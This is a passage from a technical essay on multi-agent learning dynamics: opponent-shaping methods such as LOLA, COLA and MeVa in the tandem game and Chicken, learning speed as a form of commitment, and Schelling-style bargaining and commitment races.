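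L₁ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x*

L₂ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*

Naive pairs, as noted earlier, rest wherever *x* + *y* = 1, with losses that add up to zero.

At a look-ahead rate of 1, Willi and colleagues show by induction that the order-*n* step is

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + *x* + *y*)

for both players. Suppose the pair starts at a naive resting point, with *x* and *y* both at 0.5.

| Order of both learners | Step each one takes | Loss to each after one joint step |
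|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 72 |
| 2 | 12 | 600 |
| 3 | 28 | 3,192 |

The growth comes from the naive step, 2 − 2(*x* + *y*). For every unit of effort player 1 adds, a naive player 2 would take away two, so pedalling harder appears to player 1 to reduce the total. At order 2, player 1 expects a push of 4 from player 2, but it still expects player 2 to take away two units for each one player 1 adds, so it concludes that it has to push harder to make a more determined opponent back down.

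The same recursion does converge at smaller look-ahead rates, those below 0.375. This fits the measurements of Willi and colleagues, in which the inconsistency shrank with rising order at a rate of 0.3 but not at 0.5. The next table gives the two players' joint loss once their strategies stop changing, calculated from the recursion.

| Look-ahead rate | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Consistent |
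|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 12 | −0.21 | 4.50 | 1.00 |

Learners of successive orders alternate between pushing and holding back. An order-1 learner predicts that its opponent will yield, so it pushes. An order-2 learner predicts that its opponent will push, so it holds back, and at a rate of 0.25 an order-2 pair does slightly better than a naive pair. An order-3 learner predicts that its opponent will hold back, so it pushes again. The swings get smaller as the order rises, and behavior approaches the consistent solution.

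This is clearest at a rate of 0.5. A naive opponent would then restore the total to exactly 1 after any move, so an order-1 learner sees no downside to pedalling harder and adds 1 to its effort at every update, whatever its current effort. An order-2 learner predicts this constant increase and reduces its own effort whenever the total is above zero.

### Why correct predictions don't bring peace

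Consistent learners in the tandem game still do worse than naive ones. Their joint loss at rest is 4α, which is far below that of order-1 learners at a rate of 0.25 but never reaches zero. Willi and colleagues disproved researchers' earlier suspicion that LOLA pushes players off good resting points because its model of the opponent is wrong. They give a consistent solution at a rate of 1 that preserves none of the game's stable resting points, and they show that no consistent solution made of linear rules preserves more than one, whatever the rate.

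The proof assumes that such a rule leaves two of the resting points unchanged. Player 2's step must then be some multiple *k* of (*x* + *y* − 1). Substituting this into player 1's equation and matching terms gives (1 + *k*)² = 1 + *k* + *k*², which holds only if *k* is zero. Player 2 would therefore have to ignore its own losses and never move.

Suppose the pair is at rest with a total of 1, and player 1 correctly predicts that player 2 would yield somewhat if pushed. Then player 1 gains by pushing, so it isn't at rest after all. Correct prediction removes LOLA's mistake about who it is playing, but not the incentive to push an opponent who yields.

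Consistency doesn't pin down a single way to play, either. At a rate of 1 the tandem game has two linear consistent solutions, −½(*x* + *y* − 2) and −2(*x* + *y* + 1). With the first, the pair jumps to a total of 2 in one joint step from anywhere. With the second, the resting total is −1, but each joint step triples the pair's distance from it. Both players would need to settle on the same solution for their predictions to be right. (In practice COLA's networks came out much alike from one training run to the next.)

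One comparison separates the two things a shaper does, which are to forecast the opponent's step and to try to influence it. An earlier method, competitive gradient descent or CGD, has each learner take the opponent's step into account without asking how its own position affects that step. Its inventors thought that it amounted to higher-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues prove that it amounts to higher-order LookAhead, which forecasts but doesn't shape. In the tandem game the CGD step is

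−2α(*x* + *y* − 1) / (1 + 2α)

which is zero exactly where naive learners rest. Each CGD learner also predicts the other's step correctly in this game. The forecast is as good as a consistent shaper's, and the aggression is gone. What drives consistent shapers off the resting points is therefore the second ingredient, the credit a learner gives itself for making the other retreat.

That credit may be premature. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* points out that an opponent can't see a learner's new parameters until the next step, so the opponent's current step can't be a response to them. The shaper is therefore counting a concession that the opponent hasn't yet made. The COLA equations still do this, since they correct the model of the opponent's rule but don't change the timing.

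However, the influence term that makes learners overreach in the tandem game also leads them to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. CGD learners, which drop the term, end in mutual defection even at a high look-ahead rate. COLA learners keep it and, at a rate of 1, find something like a noisy tit-for-tat, with a joint payoff close to the best available. At a rate of 0.03, learners defect under every method tested.

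### Chicken, one order at a time

The same recursion can be worked out by hand for Chicken. This calculation is new, and Willi and colleagues do not report it. It uses the same Chicken payoffs as before, and each learner adjusts its probability of going straight. For simplicity, it ignores the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

Write a learner's slope at some order as

*c* + *A* · (own probability) + *B* · (other's probability)

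A positive slope means that the learner goes straight more often. If the opponent follows this rule with look-ahead rate *a*, a learner one order higher has the coefficients

*A*′ = −200*aB*

*B*′ = −100 − 100*aA*

*c*′ = 1 − 100*ac* − *aB*

We start with the naive learner's values, *A* = 0, *B* = −100 and *c* = 1. One round gives 1 − 100*q* + 20000*ap*, the slope already found for LOLA.

Two rounds of the recursion multiply *A* by 20000*a*² and add a constant. The coefficients therefore settle only if *a* is below 1/√20000, or about 0.0071. The consistent solution exists on both sides of that limit, with

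*A* = 20000*a* / (1 − 20000*a*²)

*B* = −100 / (1 − 20000*a*²)

The table gives the slope when both players go straight half the time.

| Look-ahead rate | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | −49 | −9 | −25 | −12 | −14 |
| 0.006 | −49 | 11 | −25 | 19 | 38 |
| 0.01 | −49 | 51 | −49 | 153 | −50 |

At 0.004, pairs of every order back off, and depth hardly matters. At 0.006, an order-1 pair attacks and an order-2 pair backs off, as in the tandem game, but higher even orders back off less and by order 6 they attack too. The consistent solution pushes more than three times as hard as LOLA, so LOLA's incorrect model of its opponent makes it less aggressive here than a correct model would.

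At 0.01 the slopes never settle as the order increases. They continue with −49 at order 4 and 357 at order 5, so odd-order learners attack harder and harder while even-order learners keep backing off at the naive rate. The largest slopes are partly due to the missing bounds, because they depend on predicted retreats to probabilities below zero. The signs start alternating before that becomes a problem, because the order-1 learner here predicts a retreat to 0.01, which is still above zero.

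An even-order learner at this rate doesn't always back off. The order-2 slope is 1 − 100*q* + 200(*p* − *q*), so the learner backs off when the two are level, pushes when it is well ahead and gives way fast when it is behind. If player 1 starts at 0.5 and player 2 at 0.3, player 1's slope is 11 and player 2's is −89. Two order-2 learners become a leader and a follower faster than naive learners would.

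In the consistent solution, *B* changes sign at the limiting learning rate of 0.0071. Between about 0.005 and 0.0071, *B* is negative and learners that start level both attack. Each retreats when the other advances, and both know it, so both advance. Above 0.0071, *B* is positive. At a rate of 0.01, the consistent slope is −200 times a learner's own probability of going straight plus 100 times the other's. A learner that goes straight more often therefore provokes the other into doing the same. Both know this too, so both back off, and one joint step takes a level pair from a probability of 0.5 to never going straight.

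So mutual understanding can support either a bullying contest or a form of deterrence. Kokotajlo's agents give in to whoever committed first, which corresponds to a negative *B*, and he expects such agents to be bullied. Learners with a positive *B* retaliate. But a learner can't reach that solution by going up through the orders, because above the limit each order is further from it than the order two below. It has to solve the consistency equations directly, as COLA attempts to do.

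### The Chicken experiments

Willi and colleagues ran Chicken with the same payoffs at look-ahead rates of 0.04 and 0.5. They expressed policies as log-odds, so their rates aren't on the same scale as those in the calculation. At 0.5, straight-line LOLA and SOS crashed, while exact LOLA, COLA, order-4 LOLA and CGD swerved.

Most of this agrees with the hand calculation. At a rate of 0.5, COLA's networks satisfied the consistency equations closely, with a mismatch of 0.03, against 643 for LOLA and 4,320 for order 4. The recursion stopped converging somewhere between rates of 0.01 and 0.05, and above that, consistent learners should back off. Learners of even order should also back off, and the order-4 learners did swerve reliably, although their update rule looked chaotic when plotted. CGD has no influence term to make it push.

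Exact LOLA is hard to explain because it swerved despite being an order-1 method. It crashed in Levi and colleagues' work under the same payoffs, so payoffs can't explain the difference. Levi and colleagues nonetheless cite the COLA paper as evidence in their favour.

The most likely cause is the look-ahead rate, which was 0.5 in the first test and 25 in the second. Levi and colleagues don't say how they stored their policies, but suppose they also used log-odds, and that two exact LOLA learners both go straight 98 percent of the time. With a look-ahead rate of 0.5, each predicts that the other will drop only to 95 percent, because log-odds policies change slowly near certainty. A crash is still nearly certain, and the learner's slope is −1.75, so it retreats. With a look-ahead rate of 25, each predicts that the other will give way completely. The slope is then +0.02, so both keep moving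 toward a crash because each still expects the other to yield.

That explains why a near-certain crash can hold at one setting and not at the other, but it doesn't fully explain the swerving. At 50 percent, an exact LOLA learner with a rate of 0.5 still has a slope of +0.54, and the sign changes only near 95 percent. Two learners with identical policies would move towards that point and crash most of the time. They avoid this if one becomes less likely to stand firm than the other and then gives way in response to the other's firmness, so the result may depend on how unequal the starting policies are and how long training lasts.

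Results in the rest of the literature vary just as much. Lu and colleagues, who give LOLA's exact formula, also found that it did badly against itself. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) used the same set-up, but its LOLA pairs averaged only −1.64. If a crash also scored −100 there, they crashed in fewer than two rounds out of a hundred. Rerunning exact LOLA over a grid of learning rates, look-ahead rates and starting policies would take an afternoon. Until someone does, the safest reading is that exact LOLA can crash against itself and that a very large look-ahead rate makes this more likely.

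The effect of consistency is clearer in the ultimatum game. Willi and colleagues found that, at a high look-ahead rate, only COLA reached the even split every time. At low rates, every method ended with the uneven split. The even split is also what the responder gets by leading, that is, by refusing anything less. Consistent learning therefore settled this contest in the responder's favour, with the proposer giving way, although most people would call the result fair.

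### Looking further than one step

Cooijmans and colleagues identify a second flaw in LOLA, which COLA's equations share. A shaper accounts for its opponent's future learning but treats its own policy as fixed. In their method, MeVa, each learner estimates the payoffs it will collect over all future learning, giving less weight to later updates and assuming that both players will keep learning in this same way. It then moves its policy in the direction that raises this estimate fastest.

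In Chicken, MeVa scored 0.96 against a naive learner, which is nearly all that a leader can get, and averaged −0.08 against a copy of itself. Unlike LOLA, it both leads when the other side follows and avoids the crash when it doesn't. But the evidence that separately developed systems would avoid a crash is weaker than it looks, because paired MeVa learners share one model of how learning will unfold. They can more easily agree on who yields than two systems trained by different developers. MeVa also requires access to its opponent's parameters.

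Against LOLA, MeVa averaged −0.23 and LOLA 0.14. The two hardly ever crashed, and the learner with the better understanding came off worse.

In games where both players want the same outcome, looking further ahead seems to help more than using higher-order versions of LOLA. Cooijmans and colleagues tested this on the Logistic Game, which has two stable points. Both players prefer the same one, but neither can reach it alone. LOLA reached the preferred point from slightly more starting positions than naive learners did. Second-order LOLA was unstable near the middle, and third-order LOLA did so badly that they dropped it. COLA did better but overshot at higher learning rates. MeVa reached the preferred point from every starting position they surveyed, once it gave enough weight to the future.

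### Whether it pays to climb

In their first paper, Foerster and colleagues used the iterated prisoner's dilemma to test whether LOLA would set off an arms race of ever higher orders. When a second-order learner faced a LOLA learner, it got −1.17 and the LOLA learner got −1.14, both worse than the −1.04 each that two LOLA learners would have got. Against a naive learner, the second-order method got −1.46, worse than LOLA's −1.28, presumably because it wrongly assumed that its opponent was taking its learning into account. Learners therefore gained nothing by going beyond first order, and Foerster and colleagues found these first results encouraging.

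But LOLA learners already get along in that game. In Chicken, the hand calculation suggests that when each developer chooses between an order-1 and an order-2 learner, the choice is itself a game of Chicken, with order 1 as going straight. With a look-ahead rate and learning rate of 0.01 and both learners starting at 0.5, two order-1 learners crash and two order-2 learners both back off. When an order-1 learner meets an order-2 learner, their slopes are +51 and −49, so after one update the order-1 learner always goes straight and the order-2 learner almost always swerves. Adding order 3 doesn't change the pattern, because an order-3 learner beats an order-2 learner but crashes into an order-1 learner.

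Deeper awareness therefore escalates the contest when it leads a learner to expect the other to yield, and calms it when the learner expects the other to push or hit back. Adding an order of awareness reverses that expectation but doesn't determine which learner should hold it. In the mixed pair, the order-2 learner swerves because its model of its opponent is perfectly accurate. The order-1 learner has the wrong model of its opponent and gets the +1, so a developer who cares only about winning that match has no reason to correct the error.

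## Learning speed as a form of commitment

An order-1 learner beats an order-2 learner in Chicken because it keeps pushing while the other backs off. A learner may get the same result without modelling its opponent, by changing its policy more slowly than the opponent does. The faster learner then faces behaviour that hardly changes, so it settles on a best reply to it. The slower learner leads in some games but not in others, although researchers often treat it as the leader in general. In Chicken, whether it leads depends on where the two learners start.

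### What slowness does on its own

The formal version of the rule is called timescale separation. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) study a leader and a follower that both learn by small gradient steps. Both learning rates shrink over time, but the leader's shrinks faster, becoming a vanishing fraction of the follower's. Eventually the follower has, in effect, finished adapting before each of the leader's moves. Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the pair converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium. In other games they prove convergence only to stable points of the learning process, which may not be Stackelberg equilibria.

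In this method, the leader learns slowly and also follows the two-term gradient described earlier. If it left out the follower's response, it would still be a naive learner, even at a slow learning rate.

A small market game from Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, makes the difference easy to see. Two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If they produce *x* and *y*, their profits are

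V₁ = *x*(49 − *x* − *y*)

V₂ = *y*(49 − *x* − *y*)

A naive firm 1 follows the slope 49 − 2*x* − *y*, and a naive firm 2 follows 49 − *x* − 2*y*. They stop adjusting when both slopes are zero, where each produces 16⅓ and earns about 267. Learning rates don't affect this point, so a naive firm that learns slowly ends up with the same profit as its fast rival. If firm 1 is instead a leader, it predicts that firm 2 will settle on (49 − *x*)/2 and maximises its own resulting profit, *x*(49 − *x*)/2. It produces 24.5 and earns about 300, while firm 2 cuts back to 12.25 and earns about 150.

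So slowness can only influence which equilibrium of the ordinary game a pair of naive learners reaches. The market game has just one equilibrium, but Chicken has two that matter, so speed can decide the winner there.

Loftin and colleagues designed a leader that gets the 300 without any information about its rival's profits. Their method, Hi-C, nudges the leader's output slightly up or down at random and holds it there for a scheduled number of rounds while the follower adapts. The leader then moves its output in the direction of the nudge, by an amount proportional to its payoff at the end of the period. Over many periods, the nudges that earned more outweigh those that earned less. The nudges get smaller over time and the holding periods get longer, so that the follower has time to come close enough to its best reply. In the market game, Hi-C paired with a naive learner converged to the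 leader's solution.

Each holding period is a temporary commitment, because the leader doesn't react to the follower until the period ends. The commitment only works if the follower adapts during that period. If both firms produced the leader's quantity of 24.5, the price would fall to the cost of production and both would earn nothing.

Loftin and colleagues therefore also let the learners work out who should lead. Each learner picks a role at random, with an adjustable probability of leading, keeps that role for a long interval, and then shifts the probability towards whichever role earned more. They leave open when this process settles down. It might not, because choosing a role can be a game of Chicken, as it is in the market game. There, a firm earns 300 by leading a follower, 267 if both firms are naive, 150 by following a leader, and 0 if both insist on the leader's output.

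### The Red King

Biologists have a version of the rule in which nobody calculates anything. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that when two species benefit from each other but can split the benefit in different ways, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share. This is the opposite of the usual view of coevolution, in which fast evolution wins. Biologists call that the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Bergstrom and Lachmann explain their result by arguing that slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species, which lets it commit to threats.

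University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship slowest evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) gives the example of ants that protect caterpillars from parasites in return for a nutritious secretion. If the caterpillars start to offer less, some of the ants may evolve to look for food elsewhere, which pushes the caterpillars to offer more. If the ants instead keep accepting the smaller amount, they eventually evolve to accept less. The species that evolves faster gives in to this pressure sooner.

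In the underlying model, each species contains generous and selfish individuals. Individuals do better by being selfish when the other species is mostly generous, and by being generous when it is mostly selfish. This is Chicken, and the share of selfish individuals corresponds to a learner's probability of going straight. The slower species gets a better outcome from more starting points, but not from all of them.

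### A case where the faster learner wins

Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, came across a clear exception while studying whether a stronger learning algorithm earns more than a weaker one. Their weaker algorithm has no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well as if it had always played its best single action. The stronger one has no swap regret, so it also does about as well as if it had replaced every use of one action with another. To their surprise, the stronger algorithm usually earned less.

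One of their games was Battle of the Sexes, which has the same structure as the Bach or Stravinsky game described earlier. If both players choose A, the first gets 1 and the second 0.1. If both choose B, the payoffs are the other way round, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. The weaker algorithm averaged 0.70 against the stronger one's 0.36. These averages imply that the pair met on the weaker algorithm's favourite about 67 percent of the time and on the stronger one's about 29 percent. (Two copies of the weaker algorithm averaged 0.49 and 0.58 over the same number of runs, so a gap of 0.1 could be chance, but not one of 0.34.)

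The cause was learning speed. The stronger algorithm runs one copy of the weaker one for each action and divides its feedback among the copies, so with two actions it learns about half as fast. When Xu and colleagues raised its learning rate to compensate, the averages were 0.53 for the weaker algorithm and 0.55 for the stronger.

Second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, gave a similar result by accident. At first the weaker algorithm learned faster and earned 0.41, while the stronger one earned 0.01. The correction for speed then overshot, because these auctions have about twenty possible bids instead of two actions. The stronger algorithm now appeared to learn faster, and it earned 0.16 to the weaker one's 0.03.

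Xu and colleagues attribute the Battle of the Sexes result to both algorithms starting with random choices. The faster one is the first to play its preferred action consistently, and by then the slower one can only adapt. Xu and colleagues add that this would not happen if both algorithms started by heavily favouring their preferred actions.

### Which speed wins in Chicken

A short calculation for Chicken reconciles these results. Let *p* and *q* again be the chances that players 1 and 2 go straight. Both players are naive and learn in very small steps, at rates *g*₁ and *g*₂. Their slopes, 1 − 100*q* and 1 − 100*p*, change sign at 0.01, so let P = *p* − 0.01 and Q = *q* − 0.01. Then P changes at the rate −100*g*₁Q, and Q at the rate −100*g*₂P.

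Now take the difference

D = P/√*g*₁ − Q/√*g*₂

The two equations imply that D changes at the rate 100√(*g*₁*g*₂) · D. It grows away from zero and never changes sign. The corresponding sum shrinks towards zero, so before long the difference is all that counts. Player 1 therefore ends up going straight, and player 2 swerving, exactly when

P/√*g*₁ > Q/√*g*₂

If both players start with the same probability of going straight, and it is above 0.01, the slower learner wins. Suppose both start at 0.5 and player 2 learns four times as fast. Both go straight less often at first, because a crash is likely. When player 2's probability has fallen to 0.01, player 1's is still 0.43. From then on, player 1 gains by going straight more often, so its probability climbs towards 1 while player 2's drops to 0.

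If both players start with the same probability of going straight, and it is below 1 percent, the faster learner wins. Both start going straight more often because each faces an opponent that nearly always swerves. If they start at 0.5 percent, the faster learner reaches 1 percent when the slower one has only reached 0.57 percent, and the slower one then has to start swerving more often.

Learning faster helps a player that is moving towards standing firm and hurts one that is moving towards giving way. A difference in learning speed can also outweigh a difference in starting points. If player 1 starts at 0.3 and player 2 at 0.5, player 2 wins when they learn at the same rate. But if player 1 learns four times more slowly, its scaled distance is 0.58 and player 2's is 0.49, so player 1 wins despite starting out less firm.

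The same rule applies to other two-player games of this kind, but with the game's own mixed equilibrium in place of 0.01. That equilibrium is the probability of standing firm that leaves the opponent indifferent between standing firm and giving way. In Xu and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes game, standing firm means insisting on one's favourite, and the mixed equilibrium is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Learners that start by choosing at random insist only 50 percent of the time, so the faster one should win, and it usually did. The result would reverse only if both learners started out insisting on their favourites more than 91 percent of the time.

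If every pair of starting points is equally likely, a learner four times slower than its opponent wins with probability 0.75 − *m*/2, where *m* is the mixed equilibrium. The table applies this formula to games discussed earlier.

| Game | Mixed equilibrium | Share of starts won by a learner four times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken with a crash payoff of −100 | 0.01 | 74.5% |
| Hutter's Chicken | 0.25 | 62.5% |
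| Chicken in the tournament of Lee and colleagues | 0.50 | 50% |
| Battle of the Sexes in Xu and colleagues | 0.91 | 29.5% |

Slow learning therefore helps most when crashes are worst. It makes no difference on average in the 2026 tournament's mild version of Chicken, and it hurts the learner in Battle of the Sexes. Storing a policy as log-odds would change the percentages, but not who wins from an equal start. Large steps could also change who wins, because a learner might jump over the mixed equilibrium.

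Work on the Red King suggests the same. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes Bergstrom and Lachmann's model with an adjustable payoff *k*, which both species get if both give way. A species gets 2 if it stands firm and the other gives way, 1 in the reverse case, and 0 if both stand firm. The slower-evolving species wins from more starting points when *k* is above 1, and the faster-evolving species does when *k* is below 1. At the mixed equilibrium, the probability of standing firm is (2 − *k*)/(3 − *k*), which crosses one half at *k* = 1.

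Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, moved the equilibrium by changing the number of individuals in each encounter. With two individuals, one third of each species is selfish at the mixed equilibrium, and a species that evolves eight times more slowly wins from most starting points. With twenty, about 94 percent are selfish at equilibrium, and the faster species wins from most starting points. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also switch the advantage between the slower and faster species.

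Veller and colleagues also found that the advantage may not last. Their populations are finite and mutate, so they occasionally drift from one equilibrium to the other, and in the long run the starting point stops mattering. When mutations are rare, neither a longer generation time nor a lower mutation rate then gives a species an advantage. A species that evolves slowly because natural selection acts weakly on it does worse in the Chicken-like version of the game, since it leaves its favoured outcome more easily. Learners that keep trying random actions might undo each other's advantages in the same way. But the wait could be very long, and in large populations under strong selection it grows exponentially, so the first equilibrium is in practice the final one.

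### When following is the better deal

A learner that can choose its speed isn't always better off leading. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) considers an organisation that makes decisions with a predictive model, and people who change their behaviour to get a better result from it. Spam filtering is one example. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails to get past it, and the filter leads. If the company retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change tactics once a week, spammers have to anticipate how the next filter will respond. The spammers then lead, although the company has far more computing power.

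Zrnic and colleagues cite reports of ride-sharing drivers who switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage and raise fares, and then came back. The drivers could steer the algorithm because it reacted quickly.

They prove that an organisation can bring about either order of play by choosing how fast it updates. If it updates much more slowly than the people it deals with, learning converges to the equilibrium in which it leads, and if it updates much faster, to the one in which they lead. As in the market game, a difference in speed is not enough, because the slower side also has to learn which actions work best after the faster side has reacted.

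They also prove that in one standard setting both sides prefer the organisation to follow. The organisation uses logistic regression, a common method for estimating the chance that something belongs to a category, and people try to raise their score without changing the facts the score is meant to predict. This setting lacks the first mark of a race, because the organisation would be worse off leading and so has no reason to hurry into the lead.

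### Choosing a learning rate

If learning speed affects who wins, the people who build learners have a reason to choose it strategically, and a software developer can do so directly by setting a learning rate. Biological evolution might not select for an advantageous speed. Bergstrom told the University of Washington that he didn't expect natural selection to favour slow evolution itself, even though a slow species can benefit from it.

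Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, analyse this choice as a meta-game between two firms. Each firm hands its pricing to a naive gradient learner and picks only the learning rate. The market is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a high price is the cooperative move and a low price the selfish one. Both learners end up charging the low price whatever their rates, so the rates affect only what the firms earn before prices settle. Each firm adds up its profits over the whole path, giving less weight to later ones.

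How fast a firm wants to learn depends on whether it gains more by cutting its price when its rival is expensive or when its rival is cheap. Economists call price cuts strategic substitutes if a firm gains at least as much by undercutting an expensive rival as by matching a cheap one. In that case, a firm that learns to cut its price quickly weakens its rival's incentive to cut, or at least doesn't strengthen it. The faster firm reaches the profitable low price sooner, and its rival stays expensive for longer. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that each firm wants to learn faster whatever the other does, so no pair of finite learning rates is an equilibrium. If there is a maximum rate, both firms choose it.

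If a firm gains more by matching a low-priced rival than by undercutting a high-priced one, the game has strategic complements. Cutting its price quickly then makes the rival cut faster too, so a firm may do better by cutting more slowly. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, for certain ranges of payoffs and starting prices, there is an equilibrium in which both firms choose the same moderate learning rate, proportional to how heavily they discount the future.

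Their numerical example uses these profits, with firm 1's first in each cell.

| | Firm 2 prices high | Firm 2 prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 prices high** | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| **Firm 1 prices low** | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

By pricing low instead of high, a firm gains 1 if its rival prices high and 2 if its rival prices low. If *x* and *y* are the chances that firms 1 and 2 price high, firm 1's learner lowers *x* at the rate (*g*₁/2)(2 − *y*). Each learner therefore speeds up as the other firm prices low more often. Both firms start out pricing high 90 percent of the time, so *x* initially falls at 0.55*g*₁. Once firm 2 always prices low, *x* falls at *g*₁, almost twice as fast.

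When firm 2's rate is 1, firm 1's best rate is about 0.908, but choosing it gains firm 1 very little. Solving the equations for both paths gives firm 1 an average discounted profit of about 2.518, against 2.517 if it matches firm 2. The effect is larger when both firms adjust. Firm 2 would also do better with a rate slightly below firm 1's, and the two rates are in equilibrium only when both are about 0.479. The firms then take 2.5 units of time to reach the low price instead of 1.2, and each earns about 4.29.

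Even this is faster than the firms would jointly choose, but neither will slow down enough on its own. If both learners kept their starting prices, each firm would earn 7.01. Slow learning here prolongs high prices, which helps both firms and hurts their customers.

Slow learning in Chicken has the opposite effect on the other player. A low learning rate keeps a learner close to its initial behavior. In the pricing game the learner started by cooperating, but in Chicken a learner that starts at 0.5 is quite likely to cause a crash.

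According to the equations for Chicken, two learners that start at 0.5, update once per round and have a learning rate of 0.001 each lose about 130 points to crashes before they back off, and neither has an edge. If one developer alone cuts the rate to 0.00025, each side still loses about 130 points to crashes, because the faster learner gives way after about eleven rounds. The slower learner then leads for the rest of the game. If both developers cut their rates to 0.00025, each loses about 520 points to crashes and neither has an edge.

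This has two features of a race, because a developer gains by choosing the slower learner and both lose if both slow down. But developers would slow their learners only up to a point. Two equal learners with a rate of 0.00001 each lose about 13,000 points in a standoff. In a game of a thousand rounds, a developer who knew that the other side was that slow would therefore do better to pick a fast learner and give way at once, which makes the choice of speed itself a game of Chicken.

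Nobody in these models is under pressure to choose a learning rate early. In Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' model, firms choose their rates at the same time, knowing the payoffs and the starting prices. For a race to occur, developers would need some reason to fix the rate before they knew either. Developers who fixed it that early in a Chicken-like game could easily choose the wrong speed, because the better speed depends on where both learners start relative to the mixed equilibrium.

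### Whether the other side can tell

The learners in the pricing game are naive, and only the firms that set their learning rates are strategic. This makes commitment easy, because a naive learner responds to its opponent's current behaviour and doesn't need information about its opponent's learning rate. But a firm's low learning rate can lead the rival firm's developers to choose a fast, yielding learner only if they find out about it before they choose.

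Estimating another agent's learning speed takes some effort. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the organisation can make this estimate, and point out that large technology companies already monitor how quickly their data shifts. Over a short stretch of play, however, it is hard to tell apart a slow learner, a fast learner that has reached a point it has no incentive to leave, and an agent that never adjusts.

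The error matters most when the other agent is a shaper, because in Chicken a wrong look-ahead rate can reverse the result. Suppose that a shaper with a learning rate of 0.01 meets a naive learner with a rate of 0.001, and both start at 0.5. If the shaper's look-ahead rate is 0.001, which is correct, its slope is

1 − 50 + 20000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = −39

It drops to 0.11 after one update and to zero after the next. The slow learner leads.

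Now suppose that the shaper wrongly uses a look-ahead rate of 0.01. It predicts that the naive learner will fall from 0.5 to 0.01 in one step, but the learner falls only to 0.45. The shaper's slope is +51, so it always goes straight after its first update. The naive learner then backs off by roughly a tenth per round and swerves completely after about five more rounds. The pair crashes about one and a half times on average, and each player loses roughly 150 points. The shaper earns +1 in every round that follows. The naive learner is equally slow in both cases, but in a long enough game the shaper's developer benefits from the mistake, while the naive learner's developer would be better off if the shaper used the learner's true rate.

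## What bargaining theory says about committing early and holding out

A shaper that wrongly expects its opponent to give way can do better than one that predicts correctly. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that human negotiators can likewise gain from being obstinate, unreachable or short of options, because the other side then knows that it will have to concede. Later economists turned his argument into theorems about when players rush to commit, when they prefer to wait, and how long two stubborn players hold out.

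### Commitments that cross in the post

In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Telling the seller that he won't go higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total. A seller who learns of the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

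Schelling then imagines a culture in which adding "cross my heart" makes an offer absolutely binding. When two people bargain face to face, whoever says it first wins. When they bargain by post, an offer binds its writer on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may therefore sign incompatible offers, in which case there is no sale. This is a commitment race, including the disastrous outcome in which both sides commit to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo added the idea that committing earlier can mean knowing less about the situation, whereas Schelling's negotiators understand theirs perfectly well before they sign.

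Learners that update simultaneously are in the same position as the letter writers, because each fixes its next policy before seeing the other's. But each policy binds a learner only until its next update. Conflicting commitments therefore cause a lasting collision only if both learners keep repeating them, as LOLA learners do in Chicken.

Schelling noted that a negotiator who is known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, since news of the other side's commitment can't deter him. An agent with frozen weights is similar, because the other side's commitment can't change its weights. Schelling also warned that if a buyer commits to a maximum price by betting a third party that he won't exceed it, the seller might pay the third party to release him from the bet. For an AI agent, the third party would be its developer, whom an opponent might persuade to retrain it.

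### Commitments that may fail

Crawford (1982) gave the first well-known formal account of how rational bargainers can end in disagreement this way. Two players make demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down, then decides whether to do it. Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* studies a variant in which both players learn both penalties.

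An example simpler than either model shows the incentive to commit. Two negotiators divide $10. Each can stay flexible or try to commit to demanding $8, and an attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one commitment holds, its owner gets $8 and the other gets $2. If neither holds, they get $5 each, and if both hold, they get nothing.

Against a flexible opponent, trying to commit earns 5 + 3*q* dollars on average, which is more than the $5 from staying flexible. Against an opponent who also tries, it earns 5(1 − *q*²), while staying flexible earns 5 − 3*q*. If *q* is below 0.6, trying is therefore better whatever the other side does. At *q* = 0.5, both try, a quarter of negotiations break down, and each side expects $3.75 instead of $5. At *q* = 0.9, the game is Chicken, and a negotiator who expects the other to try does better by staying flexible ($2.30 against $0.95).

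Unreliable commitments can create more pressure to commit than reliable ones, because a negotiator can hope that its own commitment will hold and the other's will fail. This matters for learners, whose commitments are mostly unreliable.

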